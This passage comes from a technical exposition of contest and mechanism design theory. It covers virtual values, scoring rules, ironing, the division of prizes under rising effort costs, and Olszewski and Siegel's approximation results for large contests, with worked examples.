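Favouring contestant 1 halves their effort but makes contestant 2 work much harder. Withholding the prize then restores contestant 1's effort to its original level.

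### Turning the answer back into a contest

Contestants do not have to report their types to make this work. Each contestant's effort rises with type, apart from contestant 2's types above 3/2, so the designer can read the type off the effort and award the prize accordingly. In the example, the designer gives each effort x a score:

- contestant 1's score is √(16x − 3) − 1 for efforts of at least 1/4;
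- contestant 2's score is √(8x) − 2 for efforts of at least 1/2.

The contestant with the higher score wins, but a contestant whose effort is below the minimum wins nothing. When contestants make the intended efforts, each one's score equals their virtual value. The table shows efforts that earn the same score.

| Score | Contestant 1's effort | Contestant 2's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
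| 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 1.125 |

Scores are capped at 1, and contestant 2 wins ties at that score. Without this cap, contestant 1 could exert slightly more than 7/16 units of effort and beat all of contestant 2's types above 3/2, which make up a quarter of the possibilities.

The intended efforts are an equilibrium. If contestant 1 behaves as intended, contestant 2 can win with probability y − 1/2 by exerting effort y²/2, for any y from 1 to 3/2. For a type v of at least 1, the payoff v(y − 1/2) − y²/2 is largest at y = v, or at y = 3/2 if v is above 3/2. A type below 1 would get a negative payoff from competing. A similar calculation works for contestant 1.

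The designer has therefore found the best rules without working out how contestants would behave under any others. This matters more with three or more contestants who are not all alike, because there is no shortcut for solving an ordinary rank-order contest between them. In the earlier example, the three contestants' highest possible types are 1, 1 and 0.4. Suppose each contestant's type is spread evenly between 0 and that maximum. The virtual values are 2v − 1, 2v − 1 and 2v − 0.4, where v is the contestant's own type. The third contestant competes only if its type is at least 0.2, and wins with probability (v + 0.3)², because both rivals' types must be below v + 0.3. The payoff formula then gives an effort that rises from 0.05 at type 0.2 to about 0.12 at type 0.4. With a fourth contestant, the designer would have one more virtual value to compare but still wouldn't need to solve equations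 simultaneously.

A contest with the scoring rule may have equilibria other than the intended one. Polishchuk and Tonis acknowledge this problem for their own contests. They cite a result that, in auction-like mechanisms with independent types, the designer can change the rules so that every equilibrium yields the intended expected revenue.

### When the prize can be shared

Polishchuk and Tonis study an administrator who divides a resource among contestants in return for their spending. They assume that each extra unit of the resource is worth less to a contestant than the one before, that types all come from the same distribution, and that virtual values rise with type. They first find the best direct mechanism. Each contestant's payment can depend on their own type alone, because replacing it with its average over the rivals' types changes nobody's incentives. This payment rises with type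 among those who get a share, so they can eliminate types from the solution and express the shares in terms of spending, which means that the best of all mechanisms is a contest.

This result gives a new argument for the ratio form, which Skaperdas had derived from conditions on how winning chances should behave. Suppose a share z is worth v·2√z to a contestant of type v, whose virtual value is w(v). To maximise the sum of w(v)·2√z over the contestants, the administrator must make shares proportional to the squares of their virtual values. For example, if types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two contestants with types 1 and 0.75 have virtual values of 1 and 0.5, and get shares of 80% and 20%. In terms of spending, this is a ratio contest in which a contestant's effective effort is the square of the virtual value inferred from their spending.

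The ratio form is best whenever the value of a share is proportional to the share raised to a power between 0 and 1, for any distribution of types. With three or more contestants, this is essentially the only case in which it is best. Other ways of valuing shares lead to other rules, including one for two contestants in which each share depends on the difference between their efforts. As the power approaches 1, the contestant with the highest virtual value receives nearly everything, as in the contests for a single prize.

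### When virtual values fall

Virtual values do not always rise with type. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, each of two contestants has a 3/4 chance of a type between 1 and 2 and a 1/4 chance of a type between 2 and 3, spread evenly within each range. The virtual value drops from about 1.67 just below type 2 to about 1 just above it, because the lower density there increases the deduction for the rent left to higher types. If the prize went to the contestant with the highest virtual value, some higher types would be less likely to win than lower ones, so they would understate their types.

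Myerson's remedy, known as ironing, treats a range of types alike. For total effort, the range in this example runs from about 1.88 to 2.21. Every type in it gets the range's average virtual value, about 1.42. If both contestants fall in the range, a lottery decides between them.

The corresponding contest has gaps in its permitted effort levels. Types in the range exert about 1.09, types just below it exert at most 0.96, and types just above it exert at least 1.25. The designer rounds any effort inside a gap down to the nearest permitted level, so a contestant can't avoid the lottery by slightly exceeding 1.09.

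### When only the best entry counts

Chawla and colleagues also find the best contest for a sponsor who values only the best entry, when the contestants' types come from the same distribution. In their model, an entry's quality is the contestant's skill multiplied by their effort, which is equivalent to the present model with quality in the place of effort. They derive a different virtual value,

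v·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − F(v)ⁿ)/(n·f(v)).

The first term is smaller than before because a contestant's effort now counts only if all rivals have lower types. If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best rule is a rank-order contest with a minimum effort of 1/(n + 1). The table compares this contest with the others for two contestants with types spread this way.

| Minimum effort | Total effort | Best entry |
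|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.417 | 0.328 |
| 1/3 | 0.410 | 0.333 |

The minimum that is best for one objective does nearly as well for the other. Chawla and colleagues also prove that in any rank-order contest for one prize, with or without a minimum, the best entry accounts on average for at least half of total effort. In the example with evenly spread types, this share approaches one half as the number of contestants grows.

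Under this objective, a designer may gain by favouring one of two contestants with the same distribution of types. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which one contestant is sure to win if their effort is high enough, which encourages that contestant to try harder. The objective rises only from 0.396 to 0.397, and they note that people may find such favouritism unacceptable.

### One prize or two when effort becomes harder

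So far, each unit of effort has cost the same. If each unit costs more than the last, the payoff formula still determines the average cost of a type's effort. But different average amounts of effort can have the same average cost, so virtual values alone no longer determine total effort.

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) starts from a rank-order contest with prizes set in advance and solves for its equilibrium, which is possible because all types come from the same distribution. When the cost per unit of effort is constant, a contestant's effort is A times the first prize plus B times the second, where A and B depend only on the contestant's type, the distribution and the number of contestants. With a different cost function, this sum is the cost of effort, and inverting the function gives the effort itself.

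Moving money from the first prize to the second discourages the ablest contestants, who expect to come first, and encourages weaker ones, who can realistically hope only for second. If each unit of effort costs the same as the last or less, the loss in effort outweighs the gain whatever the distribution of types, so a single prize is best. If each unit costs more than the last, an extra unit of cost produces more effort from someone who exerts little than from someone who exerts a lot, so the gain from weaker contestants can outweigh the loss. Moldovanu and Sela show that a second prize helps if and only if the average of B − A is positive when each type is weighted by the effort that an extra unit of cost would produce under a single prize.

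In their example, there are three contestants, an effort of x reduces a contestant's payoff by c·x², and c is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. The best division into two prizes, about 0.63 and 0.37, raises total effort by 4%, from about 1.72 with a single prize to 1.79. With a single prize in this example, the best entry fee is zero, so a designer can't get the same benefit by charging a fee to exclude the weakest contestants.

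Yoon (2014), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, later derived most of Moldovanu and Sela's results more simply by treating the contest as an all-pay auction. However, the test only shows whether two prizes work better than one, not whether a different kind of rule would do better still.

### Why a contest is the best mechanism

Zhang instead starts from direct mechanisms, and so can compare contests with every other way of using the prize. The designer has a fixed prize budget, must award all of it, and wants to maximize total effort. Contestants are risk-neutral about prizes, and each unit of effort is at least as hard for them as the one before.

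A direct mechanism could make effort depend on the outcome, for example by requiring it only from the winner. Zhang shows that this never helps. Suppose two contestants have types spread evenly between 0 and 1, and effort x costs x². If the higher type wins, the payoff formula fixes the average cost for a contestant of type 0.8 at 0.32. If only the winner exerts effort, this contestant bears a cost of 0.40 in the 80% of cases when they win. Their effort is then about 0.63 when they win, and about 0.51 on average. If they exert the same effort whether they win or lose, their average effort is higher, at √0.32, or about 0.57.

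When marginal costs rise with effort, steady effort gives the most output for the same average cost. The designer can therefore consider only what Zhang calls all-pay mechanisms, in which a contestant's effort depends only on their own type. For any Q, type v then exerts the effort whose cost is v·Q(v) − ∫₀ᵛ Q(t) dt.

Zhang then turns each of these mechanisms back into a contest. The designer infers types from efforts and divides the prize as the direct mechanism would. If a contestant exerts an effort that no type is supposed to choose, the designer treats it as the next lower effort that some type is supposed to choose, so the contestant gains nothing from the extra effort. Some all-pay mechanism is at least as good as any other mechanism, and some contest reproduces it, so no mechanism beats the best contest.

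The designer therefore cannot gain by splitting the field into smaller contests or holding several rounds, provided a contestant's cost depends only on their total effort over the rounds. Turning contestants away doesn't help either, since the designer could admit them and give them no prize. Zhang attributes the benefits that earlier studies found in such measures mainly to restrictions on how the designer could allocate the prizes. A designer who is allowed to keep the prize can do better by setting a minimum effort.

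### When the winner should take everything

Under a single prize for the highest effort, let x(v) be the effort of type v. An extra unit of cost buys 1/c′(x(v)) units of effort from this type, where c′ is the marginal cost. Zhang uses this to generalise the virtual value:

J(v) = v/c′(x(v)) − (1/f(v)) · ∫ f(s)/c′(x(s)) ds,

where the integral runs over all types s above v. The first term is the effort gained from type v when its expected prize rises slightly. The second is the effort lost from higher types, who must get more to stay honest. With a constant cost of one per unit, J is Myerson's virtual value.

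Zhang proves that a single prize for the highest effort is optimal if and only if J never falls as the type rises. If J falls somewhere, the designer can gain by moving some of the expected prize from higher types to lower ones.

Suppose effort x costs x² and n contestants have types spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a single prize, the cost of type v's effort is (n − 1)vⁿ/n, so x(v) is proportional to v to the power n/2. Substituting this into J gives J a slope with the same sign as 4 − n. A single prize is therefore best for two, three or four contestants but not for five. With five, the best prizes are 4/5 and 1/5, which give type v an expected prize of 4v³/5 and an effort of √0.6·v². Total effort is about 1.291, only 1% more than the 1.278 under a single prize. As n grows, the best division spreads the budget over more prizes.

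In Moldovanu and Sela's example, a second prize is needed even with only three contestants. Their ablest contestant is only twice as able as the weakest, whereas abilities in Zhang's example go down to zero. Zhang shows that when types are evenly spread and costs are quadratic, a wider spread of abilities favours a single prize. Costs that rise more steeply favour several prizes, again with evenly spread types. If the cost of x is x^(5/4), which rises less steeply than x², a single prize remains best for up to eight contestants.

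When a single prize would make J fall, Zhang characterises the best allocation under a further condition on costs and the distribution of types. In some ranges of types, the highest type wins the whole prize. In the others, the designer shares the prize among contestants in the same range so that J is constant, because otherwise the designer could gain by moving prize money between types. The sizes of the prizes may therefore depend on contestants' efforts. This gives a procedure for computing the best contest from its parameters rather than a closed-form solution. Because contestants are risk-neutral about prizes, the designer can replace shares with a lottery. For example, prizes of 4/5 and 1/5 have the same effect as giving the whole prize to the best performer 80% of the time and to the runner-up 20% of the time.

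### Why Zhang's solution needs identical type distributions

The argument for all-pay mechanisms also holds when contestants have different type distributions or cost functions. A contest still achieves the best outcome, although it may have to give a larger prize to someone who exerts less effort, as in the example with dissimilar contestants. Finding the best allocation is much harder in this case.

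With constant costs per unit of effort, the designer could choose the prizes for each combination of types separately, because total effort was a simple sum of virtual values. With rising marginal costs, the effort of type v depends on Q as a whole, so the effect of a larger prize for one combination of types depends on the prizes for all the others. The designer therefore has to choose Q directly, but not every Q is possible. For instance, two contestants cannot both have a 90% chance of winning the same prize.

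For n contestants with the same type distribution, Zhang can choose the same Q for all of them. If the best allocation treated them differently, averaging their Qs would produce at least as much effort, because marginal costs rise. A non-decreasing Q is then possible if, for every type v,

n · ∫ Q(t)·f(t) dt ≤ 1 − F(v)ⁿ,

where the integral runs over all types t above v. The left-hand side is the expected share of the prize that goes to types above v. The right-hand side is the chance that at least one such type is present. This leaves one unknown function and one inequality for each type, which Zhang can handle with standard methods for choosing the best function under constraints.

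When contestants differ, each needs a separate function, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and averaging these no longer makes sense. The limits on these functions also interact. With two contestants, the designer has to consider a threshold for each and compare the prize that goes to types above their own thresholds with the chance that at least one such type is present. With a thousand different contestants, the designer has to consider a thousand thresholds together.

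Zhang shows that rising marginal costs make the problem equivalent to designing an auction for risk-averse bidders, and notes that economists have hardly studied such auctions when bidders also differ in their distributions. Olszewski and Siegel avoid this difficulty in very large contests, where a limit on the total supply of prizes can replace all these constraints.

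## Replacing a large contest with one agent and a schedule of prizes

Contests between people who differ are hard to design partly because each contestant's prospects depend on what all the others do. In a very large rank-order contest, this dependence almost disappears. All contestants face nearly the same schedule, which gives a predictable prize for each level of effort, and they only have to choose the level of effort that is best for them. Olszewski and Siegel proved in 2016 that the equilibria of large contests approach the solution of this simpler problem, which has a single agent who may be of any type in the population.

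### Making a contest larger without changing its character

Olszewski and Siegel start from two distributions. F(v) is the share of contestants whose type is at most v, and G(y) is the share of prizes of size at most y. Types and prizes lie between 0 and 1, and a prize of 0 means no prize.

In the simplest version, contestants know each other's types. With n contestants, the i-th weakest has the type at position i/n in the distribution F, and the j-th smallest prize is at position j/n in the distribution G. If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four contestants have types 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and a thousand have types 0.001, 0.002 and so on. As n grows, the types get closer together but still follow F.

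The published theorems also allow private types. Each contestant's type may come from a different distribution, as long as the types are independent and the average of the distributions approaches F. A contest can therefore include both veterans whose ability everyone knows and newcomers whose ability rivals know little about.

F must be continuous and strictly increasing. This excludes, for example, a contest with known types in which a tenth of the contestants have the same type however large the field becomes. The prizes can have any distribution, but there must be a largest possible prize, because the proofs in *Performance-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2017) rely on this bound. The number of prizes should also grow with the field. If the field keeps growing but there is only one prize of fixed size, the limit contains no prizes, and the theorems show only that almost everyone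 exerts almost no effort.

### Why everyone faces almost the same schedule

Take any equilibrium, and let p_k(x) be the probability that contestant k exerts effort of at most x. If contestant i exerts slightly more than x, their expected position, counted from the bottom as a fraction of the field, is

A_i(x) = (1/n) · (1 + the sum of p_k(x) over all the rivals k).

Two contestants who make the same effort have the same rivals, except that each is a rival of the other. In a contest with n contestants, their expected positions therefore differ by at most 1/n, however different the two contestants are. With 1,000 contestants, the difference is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

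A contestant's actual position can differ from the expected one because rivals randomise or have private types. Their random choices and types are independent across rivals, so most of the luck averages out. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the position differing from its expected value by more than δ is less than 2·exp(−2δ²(n − 1)). The chance of a difference of more than five percentage points is below 1.4% with 1,000 contestants and below one in 10²¹ with 10,000.

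G⁻¹(z) is the prize at position z, so G⁻¹(0.7) is at least as large as 70% of the other prizes. If prizes are evenly spread, a small change in position changes the prize only slightly. Each effort then brings an almost certain prize, which is almost the same whoever makes it. The effort-to-prize schedule is the function T that gives the prize for each effort. Olszewski and Siegel call it an inverse tariff, because an ordinary tariff lists the price of each item and this one lists the item for each price.

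The schedule depends on how everyone behaves, but no single contestant can shift it noticeably. A contestant of type v therefore has to

choose x to maximise v·h(T(x)) − c(x),

where h is the worth of a prize and c the cost of effort, as before. This is an ordinary choice from a list, and usually has a definite answer without any randomising. To use it, a designer needs to know T.

### Single crossing and the assortative allocation

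The schedule follows from strict single crossing. This condition means that if a type v₁ likes a prize y₂ with effort x₂ at least as much as a smaller prize y₁ with less effort x₁, then every higher type v₂ strictly prefers y₂ with effort x₂.

The payoff v·h(y) − c(x) always satisfies this condition. Type v₁ likes the larger prize at least as much if

v₁·[h(y₂) − h(y₁)] ≥ c(x₂) − c(x₁).

Replacing v₁ with v₂ makes the left-hand side larger and leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so v₂ strictly prefers the larger prize.

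When everyone chooses from one schedule, this condition prevents a higher type from choosing less effort than a lower type. Suppose the lower type v₁ chose the greater effort x₂ and the higher type v₂ chose x₁. Since v₁ likes x₂ and its prize at least as much as x₁ and its prize, the condition implies that v₂ strictly prefers x₂ and its prize, so choosing x₁ was a mistake.

Several types might still choose the same effort. But if a large group did so and there were different prizes for the places they occupied, the member of the group with the worst expected prize could overtake all the others with a little more effort. The only groups that can last are those whose members get practically the same prize anyway. A contestant of type v therefore gets the prize

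y(v) = G⁻¹(F(v)).

This is the assortative allocation. For example, the type at the 70th percentile of contestants gets the prize at the 70th percentile of prizes. The allocation doesn't depend on the functions h and c, so as long as single crossing holds, a designer can predict who will get which prize in a large contest without knowing how contestants value prizes or how burdensome they find effort.

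### The effort formula

In the contests for a single prize in the previous section, a contestant's payoff had to grow with type at the rate Q(v), their chance of winning. The same argument applies here with h(y(v)), the worth of the prize, in place of Q(v). If the lowest type gets a payoff of zero, type v gets the integral of h(y(t)) over all types t from 0 to v. Effort makes up the difference between this payoff and what the prize is worth:

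c(x(v)) = v·h(y(v)) − ∫₀ᵛ h(y(t)) dt.

This closed form gives every type's effort directly once the designer has specified F, G, h and c, even for thousands of contestants of different types.

The 2013 draft of *Large Contests* also covers payoffs that cannot be separated into the value of a prize and the burden of effort. For example, effort may be less of a burden to someone who wins a large prize. If the functions are smooth, the rate at which effort rises with type equals the rate at which the prize rises with type, times the marginal benefit of the prize, divided by the marginal burden of effort. The designer then has to solve only one differential equation, however many contestants there are.

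In the following examples, types are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a prize y is worth v·y to type v, and each unit of effort reduces an agent's payoff by one unit.

| Prizes | Prize for type v | Effort of type v | Prize that effort x brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | v | v²/2 | √(2x), up to 1 |
| Identical prizes of 1 for half the contestants | 0 up to type 1/2, then 1 | 0 up to type 1/2, then 1/2 | 0 below effort 1/2, then 1 |
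| Half are 1, the rest evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 2v, up to 1 | v², up to 1/4 | 2√x, up to 1 |

With evenly spread prizes, the formula gives an effort of v·v − v²/2 = v²/2. A contestant of type 0.6 exerts effort 0.18, gets a prize of 0.6, and has a payoff of 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. Exerting 0.32 would bring a prize of 0.8, but the payoff would fall to 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16. Exerting only 0.08 would bring a prize of 0.4 and a payoff of 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16.

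With identical prizes for half the contestants, a contestant of type v above 1/2 wins a prize worth v and must keep a payoff of v − 1/2, so all such types exert effort of 1/2. Effort plays the role that price plays in a market. When a prize requires effort of 1/2, exactly half the contestants want one, which matches the supply.

In the last example, the types below 1/2 compete for the evenly spread prizes. Type v gets a prize of 2v, which is worth 2v² to it, and must keep a payoff of v², so its effort is also v². Effort reaches 1/4 at type 1/2, where the top prizes begin. All higher types get the top prize for the same effort of 1/4, and none of them gains by exerting more effort.

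Nobody had solved finite contests that mix identical and different prizes in this way when Olszewski and Siegel wrote the draft. The formula is just as easy to use when the worth of a prize rises with the cube of its rank, so that h(y) = y³. If types and prizes are evenly spread, it gives an effort of v⁴ − v⁴/4 = 3v⁴/4.

### The two approximation theorems

Theorem 1 applies when strict single crossing holds and the prizes have no gaps, so that some prizes lie in every interval between 0 and 1. Many prizes may still be identical, as in the last example in the table. For any margin of error ε, however small, there is a number N such that the following holds in every equilibrium of every contest in the sequence with at least N contestants:

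- a contestant of type v gets, with a probability close to 1, a prize within ε of y(v);
- the contestant's effort is certain to be within ε of x(v), even if the contestant randomises.

Theorem 2 allows gaps between prizes but has a weaker conclusion. With probability at least 1 − ε, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the contestants get a prize within ε of the predicted one. The same bounds hold for effort.

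Both theorems apply to every equilibrium. A small contest can have equilibria with different total effort, but in large contests with strict single crossing, average effort per contestant is close to the average of x(v) in every equilibrium.

Other work on games with many players often studies approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a little by changing strategy. Such a result would show that contestants have little to gain by departing from x(v) if everyone else follows it, but would not rule out quite different behavior in an exact equilibrium. Olszewski and Siegel show that contestants behave much as x(v) prescribes in exact equilibria too.

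Private information also makes little difference to total effort in the limit, as Olszewski and Siegel point out in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*. Suppose n contestants compete for prizes of 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and each has a private type drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A contestant of type v expects to beat a fraction v of the n − 1 rivals and exerts an equilibrium effort of exactly (1 − 1/n)·v²/2. With 100 contestants, this is 1% below the limit of v²/2. If the types are instead known and evenly spaced, contestants use mixed strategies that only an algorithm can find, but their efforts approach the same limit.

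Neither theorem specifies how large N has to be. The proof shows that the differences vanish as the contest grows, but not how fast.

### How the proof works

The full proof is in Olszewski and Siegel (2016), *Supplement to “Large Contests”*. For prizes without gaps, it runs as follows.

1. Choose an equilibrium for each size of contest. Average the expected positions A_i(x) over all contestants, and let Tₙ(x) be the prize at the average position. Tₙ is the average schedule in the contest with n contestants, and it never falls as effort rises.
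2. By a theorem of Helly, any sequence of such functions has a subsequence that approaches a limit at every effort. Call this limit T.
3. T has no jumps. If it jumped at some effort, a contestant just below the jump could get a much better prize for a tiny amount of extra effort. In a large contest, nobody would stay just below it, and there would be a range of unused efforts. But an equilibrium cannot have an unused range with people above it, because someone at the bottom of the higher group could exert less without losing a place or, if there was a tie, exert slightly more and win it. So nobody would exert more than the unused range either, and the best prize would already be available below the jump.
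4. Find each type's best efforts under T. Any effort that is not close to a best one costs the contestant at least some fixed amount. When the contest is large enough, the contestant's real prospects are so close to T that this effort is a mistake in the real contest too. Every equilibrium effort is therefore close to a best choice under T.
5. Each type has only one best effort. Suppose type v had two, x₁ and a higher effort x₂. By single crossing, lower types would choose at most x₁ and higher types at least x₂, which would leave only types very close to v in between. Since there are few of them, a contestant who moved up through this range would overtake hardly anyone. The upper part of the range would not be worth its cost, and nobody would use it. Then, as in step 3, nobody would exert more, and a slightly lower effort than x₂ would bring the same prize.
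6. Effort therefore rises with type, prizes follow the assortative allocation, and efforts follow x(v).

Although step 2 uses only a subsequence of contests, the conclusion covers every sufficiently large contest. If equilibria of ever larger contests stayed away from the predicted outcome, the same steps would show that some of them approach it, which is a contradiction.

Strict single crossing enters only at step 5. The first four steps hold without it, which later makes a more general theorem possible.

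### Checking the limit with evenly spaced prizes

Bulow and Levin's hospital model, in which contestants randomise over staggered intervals, is the finite version of the first example. With n contestants, the i-th weakest has type i/n, and the prizes are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1.

The limit formula, v²/2, is badly wrong for a very small contest. With three contestants, it gives an effort of 0.5 for the strongest, who actually exerts between 0.04 and 0.26. But each contestant's range of effort narrows as the contest grows. Under Bulow and Levin's equilibrium conditions, the strongest contestant's range is about 0.065 wide with 100 contestants and 0.007 with 10,000.

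The reason is that competition is local. Olszewski and Siegel use a result of Bulow and Levin to show that only about √(2m) contestants are active around the efforts of the m-th weakest contestant. In the middle of a field of 100, this is about 10 contestants, or a tenth of the field, but in a field of 10,000 it is about 100, or a hundredth.

Since the active contestants have nearly the same type v, the effort needed to move up one place is easy to work out. At a contestant's best choice of effort, an extra unit must raise the expected prize by 1/v. Neighbouring prizes differ by 1/n, so moving up one place takes about v/n of effort. Type v has about v·n places below, and the effort needed for each rises steadily from almost nothing to v/n, averaging v/(2n). The total effort is therefore about v·n × v/(2n) = v²/2.

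### What becomes weaker when prizes have gaps

Clark and Riis's contests are the finite version of the second example, with identical prizes for half the field. The strongest contestants all use efforts up to 1/2, but some of them also use much lower efforts. The table gives the lowest effort used by contestants of various types, calculated from Clark and Riis's formula.

| Type | 100 contestants | 10,000 contestants | Limit |
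|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.274 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

For any fixed type above 1/2, the lowest effort approaches 1/2 as the contest grows. But however large the contest, contestants with types just above 1/2 sometimes exert much less, and the weakest of them sometimes exerts almost nothing. Among 100 contestants, 17 of those with types above 1/2 sometimes exert less than 0.45. Among 10,000, 153 do, but they are only 1.5% of the field. Theorem 2 therefore has to exempt a small fraction of the contestants.

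The underlying problem is that a contestant's approximate position no longer determines the prize. Around the middle of this field, two contestants one place apart can receive prizes of 1 and 0. As the number of contestants grows, an effort of 1/4 would win a prize about 50% of the time for a contestant with a type above 1/2, but only about 15% of the time for one with a type below 1/2, even though it gives both almost exactly the same expected position.

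A weaker contestant has a lower chance of a prize at the same effort because they face one more rival. If there are m prizes, the m + 1 strongest contestants compete for them. Each of these wins a prize with an effort of 1/4 if at least one of the m others exerts less. A weaker contestant who joined in would need at least two of the m + 1 to exert less. In a large contest, there is about a 50% chance that no rival exerts less than 1/4 and about a 35% chance that exactly one does. A strong contestant therefore wins a prize with a chance of about 50%, and the weaker contestant would win one with a chance of about 15%.

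The proof of Theorem 2 has to allow for this. The limit schedule now jumps wherever there is a gap between prizes, and a type at the edge of a gap can have two best efforts. In the example, type 1/2 is indifferent between exerting nothing and exerting 1/2. The supplement shows that such types make up a zero share of the population and that hardly anyone uses the efforts between the two choices. In a large contest, the designer can therefore still predict the average effort and the behaviour of most contestants, but not what a particular contestant near the cut-off will do.

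### Without single crossing

Single crossing fails in some natural contests. The simplest case is when contestants are identical. Labels that distinguish them then have no effect on their preferences, so a higher label does not imply a stronger preference for large prizes. *Large contests without single crossing* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2022) shows that part of the approximation still holds.

The average outcome of an equilibrium is the joint distribution of types, prizes and efforts over the whole field. Their theorem says that in a large enough contest, every equilibrium has an average outcome close to one that a single agent could produce by always choosing a best effort under some schedule of prizes. Two outcomes are close if any quantity that depends smoothly on type, prize and effort has nearly the same average in both. The agent may have several best efforts and may randomise among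 them, and different equilibria may require different choices.

An example that Olszewski and Siegel (2015) gave in a draft of the paper shows why the theorem covers only averages. In a version with 50 prizes and contestants numbered 1 to 101, each prize is worth 1 to every contestant. In one equilibrium, the 50 even-numbered contestants exert no effort, and the 51 odd-numbered ones compete. Each active contestant exerts more effort than x with probability (1 − x)^(1/50). An active contestant who exerts x fails to win a prize only if all 50 active rivals exert more, which happens with probability 1 − x. An effort of x therefore wins with probability x, and the expected payoff is x − x = 0 at every effort level. An idle contestant who decided to compete would have to beat at least two of the 51 active contestants, and the expected payoff would be negative.

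The active contestants exert 0.98 on average and win a prize 98% of the time. In larger contests of the same kind, both figures approach 1. The limit schedule gives nothing for an effort below 1 and a prize for an effort of 1, and the single agent is indifferent between exerting 0 and exerting 1. Near any point in the numbering, half the contestants are active and half are idle. To match the average outcome, the agent must therefore choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent's label. No contestant does this, because each is either always idle or almost always exerts an effort close to 1.

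The same contest has other equilibria. In one, contestants 1 to 50 are idle and the rest compete, and the matching agent exerts effort 0 when its label is in the lower half and effort 1 when its label is in the upper half. In another, all 101 contestants use the same mixed strategy, and in larger contests of this kind each of them exerts effort close to 0 about half the time and close to 1 otherwise. This equilibrium has almost the same average outcome as the one in which the even-numbered contestants are idle, but individuals behave quite differently in the two, so we can't infer what each contestant does from the average outcome.

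Total effort averages 50 in all three equilibria, because contestants' payoffs are zero and they spend on average what the prizes are worth. All three also lead to the same schedule of prizes. A designer who cares only about total effort can therefore use the limit without knowing which equilibrium contestants will play, but one who wants most people to take part cannot.

There can be many matching mechanisms even when the contest has only one equilibrium. Yasar Barut and Dan Kovenock studied identical contestants who compete for different prizes. If everyone values the prizes at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, each contestant is equally likely to exert any effort between 0 and 1 − 1/n. In the limit as n grows, an effort of x brings a prize of x, and everyone is indifferent among all efforts. An agent who chose at random would match the equilibrium, but an agent who always exerted an effort equal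 to their label would do just as well under the same schedule, so the schedule alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

### When individual behaviour is predictable again

*Large contests without single crossing* also gives conditions for a stronger approximation. If each type has only one best effort under the limit schedule, every contestant in a large contest exerts close to that effort and is very likely to get a prize close to the one the schedule assigns to it. Single crossing guaranteed this property in step 5 of the earlier proof, but some contests have it without single crossing.

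When a contestant's payoff is the worth of the prize minus effort, the approximating allocation maximises the total worth of the prizes to the people who get them. Each contestant already has the effort and prize they like best from the schedule, so reassigning the same prizes, with the efforts the schedule attaches to them, cannot raise the contestants' total payoff. Total effort stays the same under any such reassignment, so the total worth of the prizes cannot rise either.

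The two results can be enough to solve a contest without single crossing. Suppose that types and prizes are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that a prize y is worth

2y + v·y·(1 − (v − y)²)

to type v. Everyone prefers larger prizes, but a prize is worth less to a contestant if it is far from their type, as a place on a very demanding course may be to a weak student. Single crossing fails. Moving from a prize of 0.5 to a prize of 1 is worth 1 to type 0 but only about 0.98 to type 0.2.

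The total worth of the prizes is still highest when type v gets prize v. This assignment avoids any loss from a poor match and maximizes the average of v·y. No other assignment does both, so it must be the limit.

The efforts follow from the schedule. For type v to choose prize v, a slightly larger prize must cost exactly what it is worth to that type, and this requires an effort of 2y + y²/2 for prize y. A contestant of type v who chooses prize y then has a payoff of

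v·y − y²/2 − v·y·(v − y)².

The first two terms together are largest at y = v, where the last term is zero. The last term never raises the payoff, so prize v is type v's only best choice. In a large contest, each contestant exerts effort close to 2v + v²/2 and is very likely to get a prize close to v, just as if single crossing had held.

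## The best division of prizes in a large contest

The limit of a large contest gives every type's effort for any set of prizes, so a designer can ask which prizes draw out the most effort. Olszewski and Siegel (2020), in *Performance-maximizing large contests*, answer this question for rank-order contests with many contestants, who may differ in ability and may or may not know each other's types. The designer can spend at most B per contestant on prizes and wants as much total effort as possible. No single prize may exceed a cap, M. The method has three steps:

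1. For any given prizes, replace the contest with its limit, in which type v gets the prize y(v) and exerts the effort x(v).
2. Prove that the prizes that are best in the limit are nearly best in a large finite contest.
3. Find the best prizes in the limit.

The approximation theorem in the previous section takes care of step 1.

### Why the second step needs a proof

By the theorem, the approximation is accurate once a contest has at least N contestants, but N may depend on the prizes. A designer compares infinitely many sets of prizes, and there may be no N that works for all of them.

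To see what could go wrong, imagine prize schemes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose scheme 50 produces an extra unit of effort per contestant in a contest with exactly 50 contestants and nothing extra in any other, scheme 51 does the same with 51, and so on. Each scheme loses its advantage as the contest grows, so in the limit they all look equally good, even though in a contest of any size one scheme is a full unit better than the rest.

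Olszewski and Siegel rule this out by contradiction:

1. For each number of contestants n, take the best prizes. Because all prizes lie between 0 and M, some sequence of ever larger contests has best prizes whose distributions approach a limit, G.
2. The approximation theorem applies to this sequence, so effort per contestant approaches the effort that G produces in the limit.
3. Suppose another distribution, G*, satisfies the budget and does better than G in the limit. The designer could then offer n prizes that follow G*, and effort per contestant would approach this higher level.
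4. In a large enough contest, these prizes would beat the ones that were supposed to be best. So G must be best in the limit.

By the same argument, as the contest grows, the highest effort per contestant that any prizes can produce approaches the maximum in the limit. A designer who copies the limit solution comes close to this maximum in every equilibrium, so the designer does not need to know which equilibrium the contestants will play.

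### What happens when one prize rises

Suppose each unit of effort costs one unit. The effort formula then has the same form as the one for a single prize and private types, with h(y(v)), the worth of type v's prize, in place of the chance of winning. Effort per contestant is therefore

∫ h(y(v))·w(v)·f(v) dv, where w(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

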